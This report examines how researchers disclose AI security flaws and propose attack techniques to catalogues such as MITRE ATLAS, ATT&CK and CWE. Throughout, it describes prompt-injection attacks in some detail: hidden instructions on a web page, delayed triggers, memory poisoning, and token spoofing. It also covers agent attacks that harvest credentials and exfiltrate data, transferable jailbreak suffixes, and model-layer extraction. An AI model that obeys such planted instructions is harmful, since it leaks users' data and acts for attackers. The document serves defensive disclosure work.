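3. The finder downloads a report in a format that other organisations' software can process. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy.
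4. If the finder wants, the system suggests recipients and sends them the report. The choice includes dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and flaw databases.

If the finder answers yes to the question about abuse material, the form stops the normal submission and gives guidance on contacting the proper authorities. Even possessing or sending such evidence may be illegal, so the finder should not attach it to an ordinary report.

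For a technique that works on many models, sending one report to everyone is attractive because it is quick. The team with the cake page could write to its three developers and a dozen others in an afternoon. But the report would not settle which of them should act, and a developer could still reject it as out of scope. Wide distribution also tells more people about an unfixed technique. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collections of flaws could attract attackers and that people could abuse the mailing system.

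Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, but so far there is little evidence that it works. Security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had found earlier, and the designers fixed the parts that confused them. Nobody has yet measured whether the form increases reporting or leads to faster fixes. The categories are also ambiguous, even in the paper's sample report, which marks researchers' extraction of part of an OpenAI model as harm that has already happened in the real world.

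### How four disclosures turned out

**Trojan Source and Bad Characters.** Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge had an unusual chance to compare AI suppliers with other software makers. Trojan Source uses characters that control text direction to make the source code a reviewer sees differ from the code a compiler translates for the computer. Bad Characters, which Boucher developed with other colleagues, uses related tricks, such as invisible or lookalike characters, to mislead systems that process language.

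Before publication, the researchers told 19 suppliers of software tools and four suppliers of large language-processing systems, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes a 99-day embargo for Trojan Source that led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories. Piao and colleagues write that Boucher's team received little response from the suppliers of language-processing systems and that most of them did not implement fixes at the time.

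A lack of remedies can't fully explain the suppliers' inaction, because Boucher's team had also published defences against Bad Characters. The suppliers may not have seen a mistranslation or a missed insult as a security problem. Four suppliers are too few to say much about the industry.

Both techniques still worked after the fixes. A compiler that warns about suspicious characters protects its own users, but the characters have legitimate uses in written text, and tools without the check are still exposed. Attackers have since used invisible characters to hide prompt injections, the variation mentioned in ATT&CK.

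*Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson's paper on the disclosure process, compares firms with non-profits, and firms that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced them. Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the paper, also titled *Talking Trojan* (2022), describes a mess of web forms, bounty platforms, emails and encrypted mailing lists. It also warns that the incentives of commercial bug bounties can clash with disclosure to many vendors. This is plausible because a bounty programme handles one vendor's flaws and may restrict what the finder can tell others.

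In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search on openly available models to find suffixes, strings of text that made a model more likely to comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Some suffixes also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect. Their best reported success rate was about 88% on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% on Claude 2, so the attack still needed testing on each system.

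The researchers told the companies behind the commercial models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, shortly before publication. *Wired* reported in August 2023 that the companies had blocked the published strings but not the general method. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Longer notice would have helped the companies block more strings, but nobody then had a reliable fix for the method. No company could recall the copies of open models that people had already downloaded.

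*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary queries to some commercial models revealed more about the final layer than the companies intended. For two older OpenAI models, the researchers recovered the whole layer, apart from some mathematical ambiguity, for less than $20.

Before publishing "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" in March 2024, the researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several services that weren't vulnerable to the exact attack, in case a variation worked. They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting layers from its models and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

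The changes did not rule out the technique altogether, because the paper also describes slower versions that need less information from the interface. These remained possible in principle but at a higher cost, which is still a substantial gain for defenders. Matthew Finlayson and two colleagues at the University of Southern California independently published a closely related attack within days, which suggests that a much longer embargo would have done little to keep the technique secret.

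The EchoLeak case (CVE-2025-32711) looks most like ordinary software disclosure. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the victim clicking on anything. Aim reported this to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details came out in June. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

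In this case, the flaw had a single owner that could change the whole service, but the fix covered only one path through one product. Aim described the problem as an example of a broader class and warned that other assistants might be vulnerable. In September 2025, the security company Radware described a similar attack that stole email data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. OpenAI had already fixed that flaw, but neither fix eliminated indirect prompt injection in general.

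Results in these cases were better when developers could change something around the model, such as a compiler's warnings, the information an interface returns, or the route data takes out of an assistant. Blocking particular strings helped much less. The sample is small and uneven, but it suggests that a finder should look for a useful change to the surrounding system before concluding that nothing can be fixed.

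### What conferences require

Academic authors also have to satisfy the venue that publishes their work. In recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations, and accepts longer delays only in exceptional cases. Authors don't have to notify vendors before submitting, but the paper must explain in detail what they have done or plan to do about the vulnerabilities, and the committee can reject it on ethical grounds. USENIX Security has required a discussion of ethics in every submission since 2025.

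Machine-learning conferences ask broader questions. ICML requires a statement about a paper's potential impact on society, and authors who see nothing particular to highlight can use a short standard sentence from its template. The NeurIPS 2025 checklist includes questions about harmful uses and about safeguards for releasing risky models or data. Neither the statement nor the checklist sets a number of days for notifying developers.

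One conference may ask a detailed question about disclosure for a jailbreak paper, while another asks a general question about social impact for the same paper. The stricter rule is the better default, because an attacker can use the method wherever it is published. Authors should also count the notice period back from the first public version, because a notice period before the conference is useless if a preprint is posted on the day of submission.

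### What the finder owes developers in any case

Before publishing a description that others could use, the team should notify the developer of every live system on which it has shown that the technique works. This duty holds even if a vendor's scope rules exclude the technique, because the vendor's users are just as exposed. Those rules may still determine whether the team gets paid, and they affect its legal position. If a company has no reporting channel, the team can try a general security contact and then a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

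The report should include the hidden sentence, the assistant's version and response, the date, how the team accessed the assistant, and how many attempts succeeded. The team should also describe the technique in general terms and include a few variations. Otherwise the developer may reasonably think that blocking one sentence solves the problem.

The team should state when it plans to publish and what is already public, even if the form has no field for this. A developer without a complete fix can still use the 45 to 90 days common in software disclosure to limit the damage, for instance by stopping an assistant from sending email after it reads an untrusted page. If attackers are already using the technique, the team should tell the developer immediately and has much less reason to delay a public warning.

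The team has a weaker duty to developers whose systems it hasn't tested, since nobody can write to every company that uses a language model. But a technique that works on three assistants from different companies probably works on others. Carlini and colleagues set a good example by also warning services that might be vulnerable to a variation of their attack. A reasonable effort would be to notify the main model providers and a coordinator who can reach more companies.

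Before publication, the team should test any changes the developers have made, if it can do so legally and safely. The paper should then make clear whether a fix stops the technique or only the examples the team reported. "We notified the vendor and it fixed the issue" would be misleading if a reworded version of the attack still works.

The team has these duties whether it proposes a catalogue entry, writes a gap note or does neither.

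## How a technique gets into a catalogue

Suppose the baker rewrites the hidden sentence on the cake page. It now tells the assistant to behave normally until the visitor mentions a birthday, and then to recommend the bakery. A visitor reads the recipe, chats with the assistant about other things, mentions her daughter's birthday ten minutes later and gets an advertisement. A team that makes this work in its laboratory might reasonably think that the entry for indirect prompt injection misses something. (Since September 2025, ATLAS has had an entry called "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered" that seems to cover the trick. Assume for now that it doesn't exist.)

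If the team wants a new entry, its main problem is evidence. ATT&CK's maintainers would turn the proposal down because no real attacker is known to have used the technique. ATLAS's maintainers could accept it and label it as a research result. Although MITRE runs both catalogues, a refusal from one is a poor guide to the team's chances with the other.

### From draft to published entry

MITRE gives ATT&CK's contributors fairly explicit instructions, and most of the work they involve is useful for a proposal to any catalogue.

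1. The team searches for existing entries and keeps a list of those it checked. The instructions in MITRE's *Contribute* include sending that list with the proposal. The team should look at retired entries too. According to MITRE (2020), in the design paper for ATT&CK, these stay in the data files but disappear from the website's menus. In version 20, MITRE revived a mobile technique last seen in version 11. If MITRE once had an entry for the same idea and dropped it, the team will want to know why.
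2. The team names the nearest existing entry. For the birthday trick, that is indirect prompt injection.
3. It explains the difference in a few sentences. "The assistant acts long after it has read the page, so a check on its first answer finds nothing" is a difference that a defender can use. "Our attack succeeds more often" is not.
4. It supplies evidence, which for ATT&CK means references or other proof that real adversaries have used the behaviour. The team's own paper can explain how the trick works, but it can't show that anyone else has used it.
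5. MITRE's staff review the proposal. If they accept it, they show the contributor the final text and give credit, as MITRE promises in its answers to common questions.
6. The entry gets a name and an identifier. MITRE tends to use a term that talks, blogs and articles have already established, so a published paper can influence the name.
7. The entry appears in the next release.

According to the design paper, MITRE accepts personal blogs and even Twitter posts as references in the fourth step if they seem reliable, but rules out leaked or classified information as a basis for threat intelligence. Its staff consider whether a source has been reliable before, whether other sources corroborate it, whether it makes analytic leaps, and whether it contains spelling mistakes.

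How long a proposal waits depends a lot on when it arrives. MITRE's *Version History* shows main releases every April and October, and the smaller releases in between mostly correct errors. Even a perfect proposal that arrived on 14 October 2026, the day after version 20 came out, would probably not become an entry before April 2027.

MITRE doesn't promise to reply to contributors or to add the techniques they propose. Its staff reject a new technique if it is hypothetical, if only laboratories or red teams have used it, or if an existing entry covers it. Other proposals can still be passed over because MITRE prioritises common behaviours with clear public references. It also uses many contributions to improve existing entries instead of creating new ones. For version 20, MITRE credited 12 outside contributors.

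### One laboratory result, two answers

ATLAS's maturity labels show how it differs from ATT&CK. MITRE defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, and the three levels compare with ATT&CK's rule as follows.

| What the evidence shows | ATLAS label | ATT&CK's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The technique works in a research or academic setting | Feasible | No |
| It is effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | Demonstrated | No, without evidence of real adversaries as well |
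| A threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system | Realized | Possibly, if no existing entry covers it |

If the team tests the birthday trick with a short script that pastes the page into a language model, the result is Feasible. If it repeats the test on a complete assistant that browses the web and remembers the conversation, it has a good case for Demonstrated. The label should stay at Demonstrated even if the assistant is a famous product and its developer issues a fix, because only researchers have used the trick. None of this work changes ATT&CK's answer.

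The label "Realized" needs interpretation. If a real bakery put the sentence on its website, ATLAS's maintainers would have to decide whether the baker is a threat actor. He probably is, since he deliberately tampers with someone else's system, but the label would then cover both a playful advertisement and a criminal campaign.

#### Why ATT&CK's maintainers wait for real attacks

MITRE argued in 2020 that the link to real incidents keeps ATT&CK focused on threats that defenders are likely to meet. Without it, the catalogue could fill up with techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or not useful enough. This seems right for such a large catalogue. ATT&CK's main part already has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, and a company trying to test its defences against all of them has little use for an attack that only works in a conference demonstration.

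The weakness of the rule is that it depends on what people report. MITRE acknowledged in the same paper that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. To deal with this, it recognised four categories of evidence:

- "Reported" meant that public sources described real use.
- "Reported, non-public" meant that only private sources described real use, though public sources showed that the technique existed.
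- "Underreported" covered behaviour that was probably in use but for which evidence was circumstantial or hard to share.
- "Unreported" meant that no source, public or private, described real use. MITRE could still include newly published red-team research in this category if it thought that the technique was useful and adversaries were likely to adopt it.

The birthday trick would have had some chance under the last category, but the current instructions for contributors seem to rule that out. An older version of MITRE's *Contribute* opened by inviting additional techniques, variations and examples, with no warning there about laboratory results.

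MITRE's documents are still not fully consistent. In its FAQ, MITRE says it also uses public research on new techniques that closely resemble what adversaries commonly do, because adversaries often adopt new techniques quickly. Perhaps its staff use such research to improve existing entries, or make occasional exceptions. A team with only a laboratory result should plan for the stricter rule, because that is the one MITRE gives contributors.

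The strict rule also works badly for some AI attacks. When criminals use new malware, they often leave a sample that an analyst can study. The birthday trick leaves little to study, because the baker can delete the sentence from the web page and the visitor thinks her assistant just tends to recommend a certain bakery. Attackers could copy the trick the day the paper comes out, but a report that satisfies ATT&CK's maintainers might not appear for a long time. The absence of reports is therefore fairly weak evidence that nobody is using the trick.

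#### Why ATLAS's maintainers label instead

In its 2023 description of ATLAS, MITRE says that it developed the catalogue to raise awareness of threats to AI systems, and readiness for them, as organisations add AI to their existing systems. Organisations would find it hard to prepare if MITRE listed only attacks that had already harmed someone, which helps to explain why it also accepts realistic demonstrations. It now accepts research results too, under the label "Feasible".

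The label partly serves the same purpose as exclusion in ATT&CK. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that lets users prioritise between emerging and mature threats. A hospital with one security engineer could start with the Realized techniques, while an AI developer with a large red team could review techniques at every maturity level.

This seems the better approach for a young field, as long as readers remember that the label measures how much evidence there is of a technique working or being in use, not how much damage it could do. An attack that anyone can copy from a paper may stay Feasible for months and then become common in a week. A Realized attack may have worked once, against a system that no longer exists. The labels also don't guarantee admission, since a team still has to persuade the maintainers that its technique is distinct and worth describing.

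### Techniques, case studies and incidents in ATLAS

A team that contacts ATLAS's maintainers should first decide whether it is proposing a technique or a case study. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the public repository behind the website, stores the two as separate kinds of record. A case study describes one attack or demonstration and links its steps to techniques. The website automatically checks the format of an uploaded case study file, but not whether the account is convincing.

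One case study MITRE mentions came from a submission about attackers who fooled a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, causing more than $77 million in losses. The submission would have been valuable even if every technique in it were already in the catalogue, because it shows what the techniques can cost.

Incident reports go through MITRE's separate sharing scheme, so a company can describe what happened to it without putting its name in a public catalogue. This protection also means other people can't cite the report.

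The birthday trick could pass through all of these channels at different times. The team proposes a technique after its laboratory test. If the team later shows the trick working on a realistic assistant, it can submit a case study, which would support changing the label from Feasible to Demonstrated. If a travel company then finds that scammers have used the trick on its booking assistant, the company can file an incident report. If the company also publishes an account, ATLAS's maintainers could change the label to Realized, and someone could send the account to ATT&CK's maintainers as evidence of real use.

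#### How open the process is

The new submission workflows that Cunningham and Dotter describe came out of Secure AI, a project the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 because its members wanted to strengthen ATLAS. By the April 2026 updates, the project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The added techniques and sub-techniques are a large share of the catalogue, which had 112 in September 2025.

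Sixteen organisations contributed to that phase, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, so a lot of recent material reached ATLAS through an organised collaboration with large companies. It is hard to tell from this how a proposal from three graduate students would do. MITRE notes that the September 2025 release included a case study from a user's submission, so outsiders sometimes succeed. A team with a contact at a member company should probably ask for advice, and everyone else should use the form.

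The move to monthly releases matters more for a small team. If the maintainers need another three weeks to settle the wording, a technique meant for ATLAS is delayed by a month, while one meant for ATT&CK can be delayed by half a year. The project also produced a first "Rapid Response Report", a quicker way for MITRE to analyse a major AI security event and publish advice. It covers events that have already happened, so it would not help with the birthday trick.

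Frequent releases also mean that names change. In September 2025, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation", presumably because "plugin" no longer described well how assistants used tools. A proposal should therefore give the nearest entry's identifier and the ATLAS version in which the team found it.

### What CWE, OWASP and NIST ask for

The other three catalogues don't wait for a criminal to use a technique either, but they want different things from a contributor.

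A CWE proposal has to describe the flaw that makes the attack possible. For the birthday trick, the flaw might be that an assistant keeps following instructions from an untrusted page for the rest of a conversation. A new proposal must include the submitter's contact details, details of the submission, related weaknesses and references, but it does not need proof of a real attack.

CWE's *External Submissions Review Phases* divides the process into four stages. The submitter first sends a name, a short description, at least one reference and suggested relationships to existing entries. If the CWE team approves the idea for development, the submitter fills in a longer form, and CWE warns that this may lead to further correspondence. The last two stages are writing the entry and publishing it. CWE's *Submission Guidelines* lists common problems with submissions, including unclear descriptions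 and missing information.

The entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, was published 151 days after it was submitted. According to its history in CWE, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it on 21 June 2024, CWE's working group on AI discussed it over several meetings and contributed feedback dated 13 September, and the entry came out on 19 November. One successful proposal can't establish a typical time, but five months is a reasonable guess for a team that needs to plan. The entry's references include an OWASP page, an explainer from IBM, and the 2023 paper in which Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection.

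Proposing an unpublished attack to CWE can reveal it long before there is an entry. Once the CWE team has processed a proposal, it moves the text to a public repository where, according to CWE, the whole community can view it and comment. Researchers should therefore notify developers before submitting, and treat the submission date as a possible publication date when planning an embargo.

OWASP, by contrast, chooses the entries in its list by vote. For the first Top 10 for language-model applications, in 2023, volunteers wrote up 43 candidate threats and reduced them to ten in several rounds of voting. A technique gets its own heading only if enough contributors think it belongs among the ten most important risks. The birthday trick would not get one, but it could become an example under prompt injection.

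NIST revises its taxonomy as a whole. It published a draft for comment in March 2023, a final edition in January 2024 and a revised edition in March 2025. The practical way to influence the taxonomy is to publish research that NIST can cite and to send comments when NIST asks for them.

| | CWE | OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A clear account of a type of flaw and its relation to existing entries | Contributors' judgement of which risks matter most | Published research |
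| Who decides | The CWE team at MITRE, with feedback from working groups and the public | Volunteers, by vote | NIST's authors, after public comment |
| Cadence | Several releases a year | About 15 months between the first list and the 2025 edition | 14 months between the 2024 and 2025 editions |
| Public reference | Required | Entries include references, but the vote decides | Needed in practice, because the taxonomy rests on cited literature |

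CWE has the most predictable process of the three for a laboratory result described in a paper. However, a CWE entry for the flaw would not replace an ATLAS entry for the technique. Developers looking for mistakes in their design would find the CWE entry, but a red team looking for attacks to try would be more likely to find the ATLAS entry.

### When a variant deserves its own entry

Even with good evidence, the team may propose the wrong kind of change. MITRE's 2020 design paper gives three ways to include a new behaviour in ATT&CK: add a technique, add a sub-technique under an existing technique, or expand an existing entry to cover it.

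MITRE's staff decide whether a behaviour needs its own entry by asking whether it differs from existing techniques in its goal or in how attackers carry it out, whether defenders need other data to detect it or other measures to prevent it, and whether defenders and red teams would think of it as separate. If attackers carry it out and defenders counter it in conceptually the same way as an existing technique, it probably belongs in that technique's entry.

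The questions about detection and prevention are probably the most useful ones for a researcher, because novelty is easy to exaggerate in the others. Three changes to the cake page would get different answers:

- The baker replaces the white text with invisible characters. A scanner needs one more rule, but any defence that stops an assistant from obeying web pages still works. This deserves an added example at most.
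- The baker makes the sentence wait for a birthday. The attack gets in the same way, but a tester who stops after the first answer will miss it. A sub-technique of prompt injection seems right, and that is where ATLAS's maintainers put "Triggered".
- The baker's sentence makes the assistant save "this user loves the bakery" in its long-term memory. The advertisement now returns in later conversations, even after the page has gone, and somebody has to inspect the memory and clean it. ATLAS's maintainers gave this kind of attack a separate technique, "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with "Memory" as a sub-technique.

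Some attacks combine several steps, each of which may already have an entry. The memory attack, for example, may start with an ordinary indirect prompt injection. MITRE advises focusing on what distinguishes the behaviour from others, so the team could propose an entry about the poisoned memory and mention the injection as one way to achieve it. An ATT&CK sub-technique can have only one parent, so the team also has to choose which technique it most resembles.

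How often attackers use a variant can also affect whether it gets its own entry. Strom and colleagues explain that PowerShell got one, even though it is just one kind of scripting, because many adversaries used it and it had its own logging and defences. A rarely used scripting language with the same technical properties might have remained an example of scripting.

These decisions are partly matters of taste, and MITRE has revised many of them at once. By 2020, some ATT&CK techniques were very broad and others described one narrow behaviour, which made the catalogue hard to read. MITRE introduced sub-techniques to make the breadth of techniques more consistent. MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020) describes the first full release with this structure, in which the number of techniques in the main part fell from 266 to 156, with 272 sub-techniques beneath them. Many behaviours moved down a level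 even though attackers were doing nothing different, so a team that asks for a technique and gets a sub-technique has not lost much.

CWE has similar trouble with prompt injection. The description of CWE-1427 mentions untrusted external sources, which seems to include the cake page. But according to the entry's usage notes, a different entry might be needed when the main problem is trusting third-party content, as may happen with indirect prompt injection. A team submitting the birthday trick could therefore argue for a new weakness, and a reviewer could reasonably reply that the existing description already covers it.

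*Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams* (stevechristeycoley, 2025) raises the same question about special tokens, the reserved markers that mark where each part of a conversation begins and ends in a language model's input. An attacker who puts these tokens in ordinary input may get the model to treat that input as a command from the developer. The proposal was submitted on 11 December 2025, and a label shows that the CWE team had assigned it to an analyst for initial review. CWE-1427 already mentions special characters and tags as a way around a model's instructions, which is an argument for expanding that entry. The argument for a separate entry is that developers can filter out a known set of reserved tokens but can't list every sentence that might make a model misbehave.

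## What became of proposed techniques and of documented gaps

The admission rules show only what a catalogue's maintainers say they will accept. A team deciding whether a proposal is worth the work would also want to know what happened to earlier ones, but there is little public record of this. MITRE's release notes list new entries and contributors but not the proposals its staff turned down, and nobody seems to follow up on gap notes.

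The best-documented cases are two batches of new ATLAS techniques, two papers that recorded gaps, and a study by Anthropic that did some of both. They help explain how each route works, but five cases are too few to tell how often either succeeds, especially since there is rarely a public record of failed proposals.

### The agent techniques from Zenity

In September 2025, MITRE added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques to ATLAS. In its notes, MITRE credits Zenity as a partner on the ones focused on AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions as well as answer questions. Zenity sells security for these agents. This batch included the entries for triggered prompt injection and poisoned agent memory, which would cover the baker's later tricks.

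The other additions cover what an attacker might do after taking over an agent. Suppose the cake page's hidden sentence takes control of an assistant that can also search a company's files and send email. The attacker could get it to list its tools ("Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions"), search the files for passwords ("RAG Credential Harvesting", where RAG means looking up documents for a model to read), and email out what it finds ("Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation"). A defender can follow such an attack from one entry to the next, which would be harder if Zenity had proposed a single technique.

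Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from another security company, counts 14 new techniques from the collaboration, while MITRE's list has 15 names. One of the 15 may have come from outside the collaboration.

Zenity had also worked with MITRE on an earlier case study. Zenity Labs, the company's research group, describes an attack in which a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details and gets a fraudulent answer injected by an outsider, who doesn't need to break into anyone's account. Zenity says many of its techniques went directly into ATLAS through the collaboration.

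Like the large companies in the Secure AI project, Zenity was a fairly privileged contributor. It had researchers, an existing relationship with the maintainers, and a commercial interest in customers using the same threat names it did.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that makes decisions and carries out tasks on its users' systems without continuous human oversight. MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on it, all dated within ten days:

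- **25 January.** A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications and, by typing into the chat interface, gain full control of the container (the isolated environment) in which the agent ran.
- **26 January.** Researchers uploaded a poisoned "skill", an add-on for OpenClaw, to a public registry. A prompt hidden in the skill could make the agent run any code on the user's machine. The researchers also exploited flaws in an interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
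- **1 February.** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker change the agent's settings, turn off the request for user confirmation, and run commands directly on the host computer. This flaw has a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253.
- **3 February.** Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, used a web page to imitate the control tokens that OpenClaw relies on. The agent then ran a script that added the attacker's instructions to its future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

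MITRE published its report on 9 February, six days after the date of the last case. Each attack became an ATLAS case study, and MITRE said the investigation had uncovered seven new techniques. A team that had sent the same material to ATT&CK would have waited at least until that catalogue's April release, and would probably have been refused. All four cases came from researchers, so even the first, which involved real systems exposed on the internet, is not evidence that a criminal did the same thing.

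It is also doubtful that this counts as a success for proposals. MITRE says it analysed incidents "reported by the AI security community", which suggests that its staff picked up public reports instead of waiting for submissions. If so, the researchers got their attacks into ATLAS largely by publishing them when many people were worried about OpenClaw, and a similar paper on an obscure agent might have gone unread.

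#### "Unique to OpenClaw"

MITRE's report describes the seven new techniques as "unique to OpenClaw", but says in the next sentence that all the techniques had been "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". Taken literally, these claims conflict, and an attack that only worked on one product would barely count as a technique.

The report's own table suggests a more sensible reading. One column lists "Unique OpenClaw Vulnerabilities". For example, OpenClaw stores text from web pages, commands from its user and output from skills in the same memory, with no record of which to trust. That is a flaw in OpenClaw, while the technique is poisoning an agent's memory, which ATLAS already listed before this investigation.

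"In the wild" is also too strong. It normally means that real adversaries have used an attack, but most of the techniques in the table are labelled Demonstrated, which doesn't require a real attacker. The exceptions are supply-chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools, which are labelled Realized. The report also mentions critical techniques that "adversaries rely on", and *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), which announces the report, uses the same phrase. The four cases show only that adversaries could rely on these techniques.

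The report also does not mark which seven techniques are new. At least five of the names in its table, including "Modify AI Agent Configuration" and "Data from AI Services", were already in the September 2025 batch. For citing the seven, the creation dates in ATLAS's data are a better source than the table.

Another drawback of the speed is that a proposal can get a technique named well before anyone knows how to counter it. For three of the techniques, the countermeasures column contains only "Still Under Investigation". One of the three, "Modify AI Agent Configuration", had been in the catalogue for about five months.

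### Five attacks that ATLAS lacked

Kiribuchi and colleagues found five attacks missing from ATLAS, and their guide contains much of what a proposal to add them would require. For each attack, it describes the mechanism, what the attacker needs, and which kinds of model are exposed, with examples from the literature.

Their comparison also suggests that the five gaps differ a lot in size. The table pairs each attack with a related ATLAS entry from 2025. The last column is a rough judgement.

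| Attack | Nearby ATLAS entry in 2025 | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Exfiltration via ML Inference API | A sub-technique |
| Property inference | Exfiltration via ML Inference API | A sub-technique |
| Prompt stealing | Extract LLM System Prompt | Recovery of a user's prompt from a model's output, as opposed to a developer's hidden instructions |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Backdoor ML Model: Poison ML Model | An attacker who retrains a model for his own use, without planting anything in a victim's model |
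| Rowhammer | Extract ML Model | An attack through the computer's memory hardware |

Kiribuchi and colleagues match all attacks that gather information about training data to "Exfiltration via ML Inference API". ATLAS therefore had a general entry covering attribute and property inference, but no specific entry for either. The case for a new technique looks stronger for adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer, where the attacker does something quite different from what the related entry describes.

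Neither MITRE's 15 additions in September 2025 nor the OpenClaw table filled any of these gaps. This isn't surprising, because both batches concentrated on agents, and most of the five missing attacks are older threats to models themselves. ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases, so their status may change, and a paper that repeats the list today should check each attack again.

For that check, starting from the nearby entries in the table and reading what MITRE has added around them is safer than only searching for the attack's name. MITRE has replaced "ML" with "AI" in many entries, and a new entry may use different words from the paper that described the attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file for July, gives each entry a creation date, which shows how quickly a gap note can become outdated. The tactic "Lateral Movement", for attackers who move from one part of an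 AI environment to another, dates from 27 October 2025, so a paper that noted its absence that September would have been out of date by the end of October.

It is harder to tell whether a gap note led to an entry. The data file has a field for references, but it is empty for the first several techniques in the catalogue, including some that MITRE has maintained since 2021. If an entry for Rowhammer also left that field empty, readers couldn't tell from the entry whether MITRE's staff had read the Japanese guide, read one of the papers behind it, or had the idea independently. A team that wants credit has a better chance of getting it if it submits the proposal itself.

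### A coverage score for 16 frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) recorded gaps on a much larger scale. It scored 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS, against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents share memory, pass each other instructions and use each other's tools.

Most of the threats began as output from a generative AI model. The team wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters, then prompted the model to look for possible attacks on each component and explain why each attack differed from threats to a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team organised the results into 193 main items in nine categories.

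The paper reports that the best framework, from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, achieved 65.3% coverage overall, yet also that no framework covers a majority of any single category. The three-point scale may explain this apparent contradiction. If scores run from 1 to 3, as the reported averages suggest, then 65.3% is an average of 1.96 out of 3, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the best framework would have about 48% coverage, which is less than a majority. On the same assumption, the average of 1.231 for threats that arise from agents' unpredictable behaviour is very close to no coverage.

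Even so, a low score doesn't mean that ATLAS or any other framework needs that many new entries, because the 193 items are of different kinds. One is a technique that someone could propose to ATLAS, in which an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday, knowing that the system will approve it automatically after two hours if no reviewer responds. Another item, about interfaces that don't show users which tools an agent has run, describes a design weakness that a catalogue of attack techniques could reasonably leave out.

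The five threats that none of the 16 frameworks covers are probably the most useful result for anyone writing proposals. A maintainer can consider them one at a time, but can't do much with an average score for a category. Named gaps are also easier to follow up, because anyone can check in a year whether ATLAS has an entry for the Friday attack. An average across the 16 frameworks could rise because a different framework had improved.

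Nguyen and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a request for information from NIST, so their findings went to an organization that might act on them. This puts the paper somewhere between a gap note and a proposal, although it suggests no particular change to ATLAS.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

MITRE added 15 entries in a release developed partly with Zenity and reported seven new techniques after OpenClaw. Neither batch included any of Kiribuchi and colleagues' five attacks. These cases may not be enough to conclude that proposals work and gap notes don't.

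But the cases differ in too many other ways. MITRE's own staff took part in both successes, so those attacks already had the maintainers' attention. Both attacks also involved agents, which companies were adopting quickly, and a proposal on Rowhammer might have waited just as long as the gap note has. The OpenClaw researchers may never have submitted anything. A fair comparison would need similar attacks, some proposed and some only noted, and a record of the failures, which nobody appears to have collected.

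#### Numbers that MITRE didn't assign

Some authors number the missing techniques themselves to speed things up. A draft note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gave its candidate techniques numbers in ATLAS's format. This is a bad idea even if the techniques are good, because only MITRE assigns ATLAS numbers, and it may give the same number to a different attack before anyone reads the draft. The catalogue grows quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and, by Vectra AI's count, 84 in November.

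Two companies could then use the same number for different threats, which is worse than having no number. This risk exists whether or not MITRE has reused any of the Alliance's numbers. Nguyen and colleagues avoid it by giving their threats codes such as "RATC_2_3", which are clearly not ATLAS entries. A descriptive name would work as well.

### Anthropic's gap in ATT&CK

Anthropic publicly documented a gap in ATT&CK and also contacted its maintainers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the attacker's actions from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted an existing category.

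Despite the perfect fit, Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK lacks identifiers for an AI autonomously orchestrating an attack's stages, deciding in real time where to go next, and directing execution without human intervention. They also say Anthropic is in "active conversations with MITRE" about how ATT&CK could change.

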